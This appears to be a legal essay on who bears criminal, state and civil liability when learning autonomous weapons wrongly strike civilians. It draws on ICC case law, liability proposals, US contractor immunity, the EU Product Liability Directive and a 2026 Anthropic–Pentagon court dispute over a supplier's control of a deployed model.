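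Afonso Seixas-Nunes (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States*, wants states to amend the Rome Statute so that *dolus eventualis* is enough for criminal responsibility. He thinks it unrealistic to expect commanders to understand neural networks, so they will depend on designers to tell them what a weapon can do. He would therefore extend the rule of precautions to the people who design and program an autonomous weapon for a specific mission. They know that its workings are opaque and its behaviour is hard to predict. If they foresee that it may cause a violation and approve it anyway, they are not criminally responsible under the present rules, because the violation was not certain. Seixas-Nunes thinks this could amount to decriminalising the law of armed conflict.

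Seixas-Nunes has identified a real gap, but his account of the case law is unreliable. He says at different points that the later judges in Lubanga accepted *dolus eventualis* and that they followed the Bemba decision, which rejects it. In a shorter article, *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (2022), he wrote that the case had "opened the door" to this lower threshold. That is true of the 2007 decision, but the trial judges rejected the threshold in 2012. Designers could therefore face it at the ICC only if states amended the Statute, as he proposes, or the judges changed their minds.

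The amendment would not achieve everything Seixas-Nunes wants. He says that designers should answer for a lack of due care in assessing risks, but a careless designer who never thinks about timber lorries has not accepted the risk they pose, so *dolus eventualis* would not apply. A colleague who raises the problem in an email and then approves the drone could face prosecution, which would give designers a reason not to look for problems.

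In 2007, the Lubanga judges said that if a risk is low, the accused must have clearly or expressly accepted that the crime might result. This test could also expose designers who did nothing wrong to prosecution. A safety engineer who measures a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and signs a form accepting the remaining risk has arguably given that acceptance in writing. Every weapon sometimes hits the wrong target, so prosecuting everyone who signs such a form would be absurd.

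An amendment could avoid this by requiring the risk to be unjustified, as the American definition of recklessness does. Signing the form would then not incriminate the engineer if the drone was meant for open sea with few civilians, but it could be strong evidence of guilt if the engineer had accepted a 10 per cent rate among farmers and lorry drivers. With that addition, Seixas-Nunes's proposal seems reasonable, at least for designers who knew where the army would use the weapon.

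### Releasing a machine that teaches itself

Designers do not benefit under negligence law from avoiding knowledge. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) examines how negligence law applies to self-driving cars in Germany and the United States. The producer of a car that learns cannot foresee everything the car will do. One might conclude either that the producer is not responsible, because the car acts on its own, or that the producer is responsible for everything, because anybody can foresee that such a car will do some harm.

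Gless and her colleagues reject unpredictability as an excuse. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot defend himself by saying that nobody can control tigers, because their unpredictability is the reason for caging them. Similarly, a person who releases a self-teaching robot among people can foresee losing control of it, and therefore has a duty to take care. On this view, designers are responsible because they could foresee that the machine might escape their control, whereas the control argument holds them responsible because the machine stays within their intent.

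A defence lawyer might argue that the machine's own decision breaks the chain of causation. The law sometimes accepts this argument when another person intervenes. If a careless driver injures a man who then dies because an arsonist sets fire to the hospital, the driver may not be responsible for the death. Gless and colleagues would not give a robot's decision the same effect, because what looks like a decision may only be bad programming. Courts also cannot punish a robot, so if its decision broke the chain, nobody would answer for the harm.

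With weapons, though, a human usually makes a decision as well. A commander who sends a drone into a forest despite a clear warning from its designers is more like the arsonist than any robot is, and a court might well hold only the commander responsible.

Gless and her colleagues would excuse producers who test their robots thoroughly, monitor how the robots learn and respond at once to reports of harm. They argue that if producers were punished for every accident, even the most careful would be at risk, and useful robots would disappear from the market. Society would accept the remaining accidents in return for benefits such as fewer road deaths.

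This compromise is harder to defend for weapons. Pedestrians run a risk from self-driving cars, but they also gain from safer roads, and in a democracy they have some say in the rules. A farmer behind enemy lines has no say in whether an army uses a learning drone. The farmer may still benefit if the alternative is artillery that would kill more civilians, so the argument depends on evidence about which weapon does less harm.

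A conviction on these grounds would be for an ordinary offence such as negligent homicide, not for a war crime. National law would determine whether prosecutors could bring such a charge over deaths in a foreign war, and a government may be reluctant to prosecute the engineers who supply its own army.

### Can a commander have a machine as a subordinate?

The Rome Statute contains one rule under which a careless commander can be guilty. Under Article 28, commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The commanders must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them for prosecution. The 2009 Bemba decision gives "should have known" as an example of a standard lower than Article 30's. The judges found that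 Bemba lacked the intent required to charge him with committing the crimes jointly with others, but they sent him to trial as a commander.

His case did not test the lower standard, because the trial judges who convicted him in 2016 found that he actually knew about the crimes, as a lawyer stressed at the appeal hearing (International Criminal Court, 2018). In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by a majority. Among other things, they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a commander far from his troops could do. A commander whose drone has lost its radio link could make a similar argument.

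Under Article 28, commanders can be responsible for crimes that they should have known their subordinates would commit. Treating a drone as a subordinate would not bring its attacks on civilians under the article, because a drone has no intent or knowledge and so cannot commit a crime. The commander also could not carry out all the duties that the article imposes. A commander may be able to stop a drone by switching it off, but cannot punish it or hand it over for trial.

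Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so they cannot apply a commander's responsibility for soldiers to a drone. One argument for changing the law is that preventing crimes matters most and that a commander has at least as much power over a drone as over a soldier. This argument has some force. States could change the law without treating the weapon as a soldier, by creating a separate offence of launching a weapon, or leaving it running, when the commander should have known that it would attack civilians.

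Article 28 still applies to the people involved with the drone. If a lieutenant deliberately sends it against civilians, a captain who should have known may be guilty too. If the lieutenant was merely careless, there is no underlying crime, so the captain is not guilty under Article 28 either.

The article is even less useful against designers, who do not command the officers using their weapons. The head of a design company is normally a civilian superior, who must have known of the subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This is harder to prove than that the person "should have known". Again, the subordinates must have committed a crime first.

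### The launcher drone in court

The drone that searched for 4 launchers among 200 vehicles shows how these rules work together. If two states are at war and the other 196 vehicles all have civilians in them, the criminal responsibility of the commander and the designers depends largely on what they knew about the false-alarm rate.

In the first variant, the designers report an error rate of 2 per cent on farmland, and the commander, who also knows how few launchers there are, sends the drone there. The probability of at least one wrong attack is then 98 per cent, which is close to virtual certainty. In the forest, where the error rate is 10 per cent, the commander could be even more certain of a wrong attack.

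The commander does not know which vehicle the drone will hit, but this should not be a defence, just as it does not excuse a killer whose machine picks its victim at random. A better defence is that the commander meant only the launchers to be the object of the attack. Prosecutors would answer that the commander knew the drone would also treat some civilian vehicles as targets. The Lubanga and Bemba rulings do not settle this argument, because neither case involved a weapon that chose its targets after launch.

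The result may also depend on what counts as one attack. Suppose the commander covers the same farmland in twenty launches, each over about ten civilian vehicles. For each launch, the probability of a wrong attack is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

which is nowhere near virtual certainty, although the danger to the farmers as a whole has not changed. A court that judged each launch separately could acquit this commander and convict one who launched the drone once. It would make more sense to judge the operation as a whole if the commander planned it that way.

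Prosecutors could avoid part of this argument by charging a disproportionate attack instead. Gaeta explains that this crime does not require an intent to attack civilians. The commander must have known that the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The commander could expect about 3.9 wrong strikes for 3.8 launchers on farmland, and 19.6 wrong strikes in the forest. The forest is a much stronger case, although a judge would have to decide whether strikes on misidentified vehicles count as incidental harm. At the ICC, the charge is available only for wars between states.

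The designers in this variant would probably not be criminally liable, since they measured the error rate and reported it. If they had concealed it, they would have controlled the decisive information, and the commander would have launched the drone without knowing the risk. Prosecutors at the ICC would still have to show that the designers were virtually certain civilians would die, and they might not have been if they did not know where the army would use the drone. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient could convict them more easily.

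In the second variant, nobody knows the false-alarm rate, but testing would have revealed it. The designers tested the drone only on farmland, and the commander sends it to the forest, where the rate is 10 per cent. A competent designer would have tested it there or warned the commander. At the ICC, neither the designers nor the commander would be guilty, because failing to find out is only negligence. If the designers warned that the drone was untested in forests, a commander who ignored them was arguably reckless, but still not virtually certain of the outcome. Without a warning, the stronger case is against the designers, for negligent homicide under national law.

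In the third variant, the drone learns during its hour by adding every vehicle it destroys to its examples of launchers. Suppose it examines 49 civilian vehicles in each quarter of an hour, and its false-alarm rate starts at 2 per cent and doubles every quarter. It will wrongly attack, on average,

$$49 \times (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16) = 14.7$$

of them, compared with 3.9 if the rate had stayed the same. But the commander may have honestly believed that the drone would improve. If the rate halved every quarter instead, the probability of at least one wrong attack would be about 84 per cent. A commander who expected that was aware of a very serious risk, but probably not of a virtual certainty.

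In-use learning therefore makes a war crime harder to prove, because it gives the commander more reason to be unsure of the outcome. It has the opposite effect on a charge of negligence against the designers, because they chose to let the drone learn from its own mistakes. The table assumes that the designers disclosed what they knew:

| False-alarm rate | Commander at the ICC | Designers at the ICC | Designers under a national law of negligence |
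|---|---|---|---|
| Known | conviction possible, especially for the forest | conviction very unlikely | conviction unlikely if they tested properly |
| Knowable | no conviction | no conviction | conviction possible if they gave no warning |
| Changed by in-use learning | conviction less likely | conviction very unlikely | conviction more likely than for a frozen model |

The commander's legal position changes if someone is monitoring the drone. Suppose a supervisor reports after ten minutes that the drone is attacking tractors, and the commander could recall it but lets it continue. The commander can no longer claim to have expected it to improve. Prosecutors would still have to persuade the court that leaving a drone in the air counts as directing an attack, but they would have much better evidence of what the commander knew.

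## State responsibility, civil liability and control after delivery

The families of the people on the bus may want compensation more than a conviction. They could seek it from the state whose forces launched the drone or from the company that made it, without having to prove a guilty mind in either case. The designer's degree of control does not decide either claim, because a state is responsible for its forces' attacks even if nobody controlled the particular strike, and a company can often avoid paying even if it had a good deal of control over the weapon.

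### Whose act the strike is

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on which conduct counts as a state's own in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, and armed forces are state organs. Gaeta concludes that the question of control does not arise. If soldiers launched the drone, the attack on the bus is an act of the state, whether or not anyone chose the bus as a target.

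Additional Protocol I goes at least as far, making a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some lawyers think this includes what soldiers do as private individuals. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, recalls the case of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage among civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. This does not prove that it had a legal duty to pay, because states often pay as a gesture without accepting liability. But a government that compensates the victims of a soldier who disobeyed it would find it awkward to refuse compensation for harm caused by a drone it launched itself.

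The lawyer Bérénice Boutin argued in 2023 that some strikes would be hard to attribute to a state because, if nobody can intervene after launch, the link between any human act and the breach is too weak. She proposed treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control, a rule that lawyers normally apply to private groups working for a government. Gaeta replies that Boutin is inconsistent. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy the weapon as a sufficient link when an operator has only a slight chance of aborting the attack, but somebody makes the same decision when aborting is impossible.

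Gaeta also points out that the Commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution. Roberto Ago, whose reports were the basis for those rules, reasoned that a state has no body and so cannot physically act, which means that attributing an act to it is always a legal operation. This reasoning seems right. Gaeta's approach also has a practical advantage over Boutin's proposal, which would let a government dispute how much control it had over its own weapon, because it leaves the government able to dispute only whether the attack was lawful.

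### Which breaches depend on foresight

Whether the attack was lawful is often the harder question. The general law of state responsibility has no fault requirement, so whether fault matters depends on the particular rule. Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, explains that the rule of precautions is a due diligence obligation, which a state breaches only by taking too little care. It refers to "constant care" and to "feasible" and "reasonable" measures. Judges applying it would consider what the commander could have known at the time, how accurate the available weapons were and how urgent the attack was. Proportionality also depends on foresight, because it covers only the civilian harm that the attackers could expect.

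Lawyers disagree about whether a state that attacks civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction, which prohibits attacks on civilians. Mauri thinks it does not. He cites a claims commission that in 2005 examined Ethiopia's bombing of six civilian sites in Eritrea and treated the errors as tragic consequences of war, for which Ethiopia was not liable. He also cites the case of a NATO pilot who twice hit a passenger train on a bridge in Yugoslavia, but this is weaker evidence because the committee that reviewed it was considering whether to open a criminal investigation. Gaeta holds that the state does breach the prohibition. The text supports her because it makes no exception for mistakes, but the little practice there is favours Mauri.

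The dispute decides the hardest of the earlier examples, the well-tested drone that attacks an unforeseeable relief convoy:

| Rule | What a claimant must show | Result for the unforeseeable convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | an attack on civilians, and on Mauri's view also an unreasonable mistake | breach for Gaeta, no breach for Mauri |
| Proportionality | excessive civilian harm that the attackers could expect | probably no breach |
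| Precautions | failure to take feasible care | no breach if the state took such care |
| Review of new weapons | failure to assess the weapon properly beforehand | no breach if the review was adequate |

States can plead ignorance less easily than individuals can. The launcher drone's designers knew its error rate, but only the commander knew how few launchers there were. If a defence ministry's own test centre measured the error rate, the state had both facts. A claims commission could reasonably ask why one part of the ministry had not told the other.

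A government could also argue that the drone's behaviour was *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made it impossible to obey the law. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the strict conditions for this defence. One condition is that the state has not assumed the risk of the event, and a government that lets a weapon keep learning during an attack has arguably assumed that risk.

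Proving any of this requires information that armies rarely release. Mauri thinks investigators will have to examine the weapon's records to tell a malfunction that the state should have prevented from an error that reasonable care would not have prevented. Families outside the military cannot do that by themselves, so a state may win a case it should lose by keeping its logs secret.

### Compensation without fault

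On Mauri's reading, nobody owes the survivors of the relief convoy anything. He calls strikes like the one on the convoy "false positives" and considers two ways the law could cover them.

Courts could interpret the duty of care more strictly. In a 2020 judgment about a school shooting, the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life by not confiscating the killer's gun, even though he held it legally and the authorities had no reason to know of an immediate danger. A court could hold armies to a similarly demanding standard. Mauri is unenthusiastic, because this would stretch the existing law and could bind only states that accept such a court's jurisdiction, which the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not.

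He prefers a new treaty based on a principle he calls "killer pays", after the environmental principle that the polluter pays. The ordinary rules of responsibility would apply if a state was at fault. Even without fault, a state would have to compensate civilians whom its autonomous weapons had wrongly attacked. Using the weapons would remain lawful, and the duty to pay would follow from the danger they create.

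The model is the 1972 convention on damage by space objects. A state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but it is liable for damage to another state's satellite only if it was at fault. Mauri explains the difference by who takes part in the dangerous activity. Both satellite operators chose to go into space, whereas a farmer hit by falling debris did not choose to take part. The same reasoning fits war quite well. Two armies that send drones against each other have both accepted the danger, but the drivers of the timber lorries have not.

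Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that states should be held responsible for "war torts", serious violations by autonomous weapons for which no individual may be criminally guilty. Her article *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to lawful and unlawful acts of war that harm civilians, whatever the weapon.

The broader version gives armies better incentives. Suppose that a mission kills one civilian on average if an army uses drones and three if it uses artillery, and that compensation for each death is $C$.

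| Rule | Expected payment with drones | Expected payment with artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Only autonomous weapons carry liability | $C$ | 0 |
| All weapons carry liability | $C$ | $3C$ |

If the drones are more accurate than artillery, an army could save money under Mauri's narrow treaty by choosing artillery, which would kill more people. If the drones are less accurate, both Mauri's rule and Crootof's discourage their use. But Crootof's would cost governments far more, which makes it harder to negotiate.

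### Consent and enforcement

No state has to join such a treaty, and the states that expect to use autonomous weapons first have the least reason to. Mauri concedes that his proposal might deter them from joining. The Geneva talks give little reason for optimism, since governments there could not even agree to negotiate a binding instrument on the weapons themselves.

The space convention also sets a discouraging precedent for enforcement. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid half without expressly admitting liability under the convention. Claims under the convention go through diplomatic channels, so victims depend on their government to take up the case. If diplomacy fails, either state can have a claims commission set up, but its decision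 is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

Victims of a drone strike would do no better in ordinary courts. State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging what another country's armed forces did in war. The courts of the state that carried out the strike may also reject claims. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims by relatives of people killed in a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, holding that German rules on compensation for official misconduct did not cover military operations abroad. Mauri therefore wants a claims commission to which individuals can apply directly, or duties that states must write into domestic law.

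Even with liability without fault, a victim's family would still have to prove whose drone it was, though not that anyone was careless. On a front where both armies fly similar drones, the only evidence may be a few fragments and a log that one army holds. A treaty could help by requiring states to keep records of every autonomous attack, and by presuming a state liable if its records have disappeared.

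Another worry is that rich states would treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. Mauri replies that the duty to take care would remain, so a state that skipped its tests and paid compensation would still be acting unlawfully. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on someone being able to discover that the tests were skipped.

Mauri concludes that responsibility gaps are no reason to ban autonomous weapons, because law can fill them. He is probably right about compensation. But Sparrow, whose argument he opposes, was more concerned with who should answer for a killing than with money. The dead driver's family still would not know who that was if a treasury paid them without admitting fault.

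### Suing the maker in the United States

The control argument should be strongest against manufacturers. Civil courts do not require intent, and a company that designs, trains and tests a product has the kind of control that product liability is normally based on. However, American law protects military suppliers from many such claims.

The leading case began with a helicopter. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and would not open against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met:

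1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat performance, and that judges should not second-guess the government's choice by making its supplier pay.

Learned models fit these conditions poorly. Suppose an army orders a drone that must detect 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag at most 2 per cent of other vehicles. The army has specified a result, but nobody has specified the rule by which the model distinguishes a launcher from a timber lorry. The company would say that the army approved the training data, the test and the error rate. A claimant would answer that the defect lies in what the model learned, which no official saw or approved. The judges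 in *Boyle* helped the claimant's case by saying that a government that orders a stock helicopter by model number has shown no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. A commercial AI model bought off the shelf is closer to that helicopter than to a weapon built to a military design.

The third condition only requires a company to disclose dangers it knows about, a weakness that also affected proposals on criminal law. A company that tests the drone in forests and finds it flagging timber lorries has to tell the army, but one that never runs the test has nothing to disclose. An army can reduce this problem by requiring the tests in the contract.

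The dispute over specifications may never matter for victims of combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. Families sued the United States and companies involved in the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Congress lets people sue the government for negligence in many circumstances, but not over its forces' combat activities in time of war, and the court extended that protection to the companies. The government also keeps its immunity from claims that arise in a foreign country.

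Thus the companies did not have to answer the families' claim that their design was unsafe. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims, as part of a settlement negotiated with Iran. A supplier is probably most likely to lose such protection if it does something the military never authorised, such as secretly delivering a version of the model that failed its tests.

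### The European directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive is much better suited to products that change after sale. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defects cause, even if no one proves they were negligent. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

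A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the circumstances listed in Article 7, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The preamble states more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This nearly reverses Matthias's argument about the Mars rover, because a learning machine's unpredictability becomes a reason to hold its maker liable.

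Under the directive, courts normally judge a product as it was when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, they judge it as it was when it left that control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it can supply software updates. A company that could send a drone a new recognition model may therefore be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the drone safe.

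Under the directive, a court may order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. One defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although member states can restrict this defence. Another covers defects that result from obeying legal requirements. A customer's specification is not ordinarily a legal requirement, so the directive contains no obvious equivalent of the American contractor defence.

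The directive's text does not exempt weapons or sales to armed forces, whereas the EU's AI Act expressly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The directive applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which includes a company's sale of drones to a defence ministry. It protects anyone who is injured, including people who never bought or used the product. If a European company's drone killed a farmer during an exercise in Germany, the wording would appear to cover a claim over the death.

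Liability for a strike in a foreign war is much less certain. The court would have to decide which country's law applied. The EU treaties also allow governments to take measures on arms production and trade that they consider necessary for their essential security. Judges would also have to decide how much safety a bystander can expect from something built to destroy vehicles. A weapon is not defective merely because it kills, and it may not be defective merely because it makes errors at the 2 per cent rate its maker disclosed. No court has yet decided such a case under the directive.

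### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about control

The directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control. That ability was also at issue in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude, Anthropic's language model. Although Claude is not a munition, both sides had to explain what power a supplier has over a model that the armed forces already use.

According to an April order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department began using Claude in military operations in 2024. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that it must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Anthropic refused to permit Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes,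 so the company challenged the designations in two courts.

The two sides may have disagreed more about who should decide than about the weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department still insisted on permission for "all lawful purposes".

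In California, Anthropic's case rested partly on its lack of access after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Judge Rita Lin found that the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model" inside the government's secure systems, and that she treated this point as unrebutted. In April, the judges in Washington told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. They had already noted that the department relied on the company for regular updates and that Claude contained built-in safeguards.

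These accounts are compatible. Anthropic may be unable to change the department's current model once it is on a secure network, but may still choose the next version. The department can test the new version and refuse it, but then it has to keep a model that becomes outdated. After delivery, Anthropic's control therefore lies mostly in choosing the next version. The safeguards already trained into the current model keep working without any action by the company.

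On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The majority accepted that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work as needed. According to the opinion, the department "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

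The court found the fear reasonable under a statute concerned with risk, but did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also quotes the majority's view that balancing such risks is for the president and the secretary. The ruling is therefore of little help in predicting how much control a civil court would attribute to a supplier after a wrongful strike.

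In August, the California court had reached the opposite result on the parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had also argued that the department contradicted itself by barring its contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. This weakens the claim of an urgent danger, though an army that depends on a tool may need time to replace it even if it distrusts the supplier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still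 pending in mid-November.

The government's central concern is sound. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, and a commander does need to know during an operation whether the software will refuse a task. But Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

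The case gives some support to the control argument. The restrictions that blocked government users show that a designer can shape what a model does long after delivering it. But this power lets the designer prevent certain tasks, not choose targets. A supplier that trains a model to refuse autonomous attacks has not decided which vehicle a drone will hit if the refusal fails. A contractual ban gives the supplier even less control, because it does not physically stop an officer from using the model.

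An army that demands the right to use a model for any lawful purpose therefore also takes over from its supplier the decision whether the model is good enough for each use. If Anthropic may not prohibit the use of Claude in autonomous attacks, the department alone makes that decision and should be responsible for it. The supplier would still be responsible for anything it concealed about the model's reliability.

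### When the army retrains the model

An army can retrain the model itself instead of depending on a supplier's updates. Suppose the company delivers the launcher-hunting drone with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The army finds that the drone misses too many camouflaged launchers and retrains it on recent footage, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. The expected number of false alarms among the 196 other vehicles on the farmland then rises from 3.9 to 9.8.

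If the old rate is $q_0$ and the new one $q_1$, the retraining accounts for at least

$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1} = \frac{5 - 2}{5} = 60\%$$

of the wrong strikes. It accounts for exactly that share if the new model repeats all the old one's mistakes, and for more if it has dropped some of them. An 80 per cent probability was too low for a criminal conviction in the earlier example, but civil courts generally require only that something is more likely than not. On these figures, a court could find that the army's retraining, and not the company's original work, probably caused any given strike.

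The calculation has a harsh side. The share exceeds one half only if

$$q_1 > 2q_0$$

so the retraining has to more than double the error rate. If it raises the rate from 2 to 3 per cent, and the old mistakes all remain, it causes a third of the wrong strikes, yet statistics alone would not prove its role in any single one. American courts have met the same difficulty in cases about drugs and chemicals. As in the criminal example, investigators may be able to settle the matter by replaying the images from the strike to both versions of the model.

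That test has limits. The company may have delivered a model that worked well but would stop recognising tractors after a week of ordinary retraining. The old version would pass the replay even if the company had known of this weakness and said nothing. An army can also change a weapon's behaviour without retraining the model. If the drone attacks when its model's score for "launcher" exceeds 0.9, an officer who lowers the threshold to 0.6 will cause more attacks and more mistakes, although the model's parameters stay the same.

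The legal position of the supplier shifts with each arrangement, assuming that no immunity blocks the claim altogether:

| Arrangement after delivery | American contractor defence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses the model unchanged | available if the army approved precise specifications and heard about known dangers | supplier liable if the model was defective |
| The supplier sends an update | depends on whether the army approved the update as well | supplier liable for defects in the update |
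| The army retrains the model alone | supplier can blame the change unless the fault was there before | supplier probably not liable for what the change caused |
| The model learns in use, as designed | hard to show that anyone approved what it learned | ability to learn counts in judging the defect |

The third row shows a gap in the European rules. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its new manufacturer. But the directive defines both steps as commercial activities, and an army retraining its own drones is not acting commercially. The supplier can then blame the army's changes, while the army can argue that it is not a manufacturer. The victims would have to sue the state under its national law, where they may face the same obstacle as the families from Kunduz.

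The state's responsibility under international law is the same in every row. Its soldiers launched the drone, so the attack is the state's act regardless of who trained the model last. But retraining can make a breach easier to establish, because the army can no longer say it relied on the supplier's tests. The army chose the new footage and produced a model those tests did not cover, so it had a duty to find out how often the drone would now attack a tractor.
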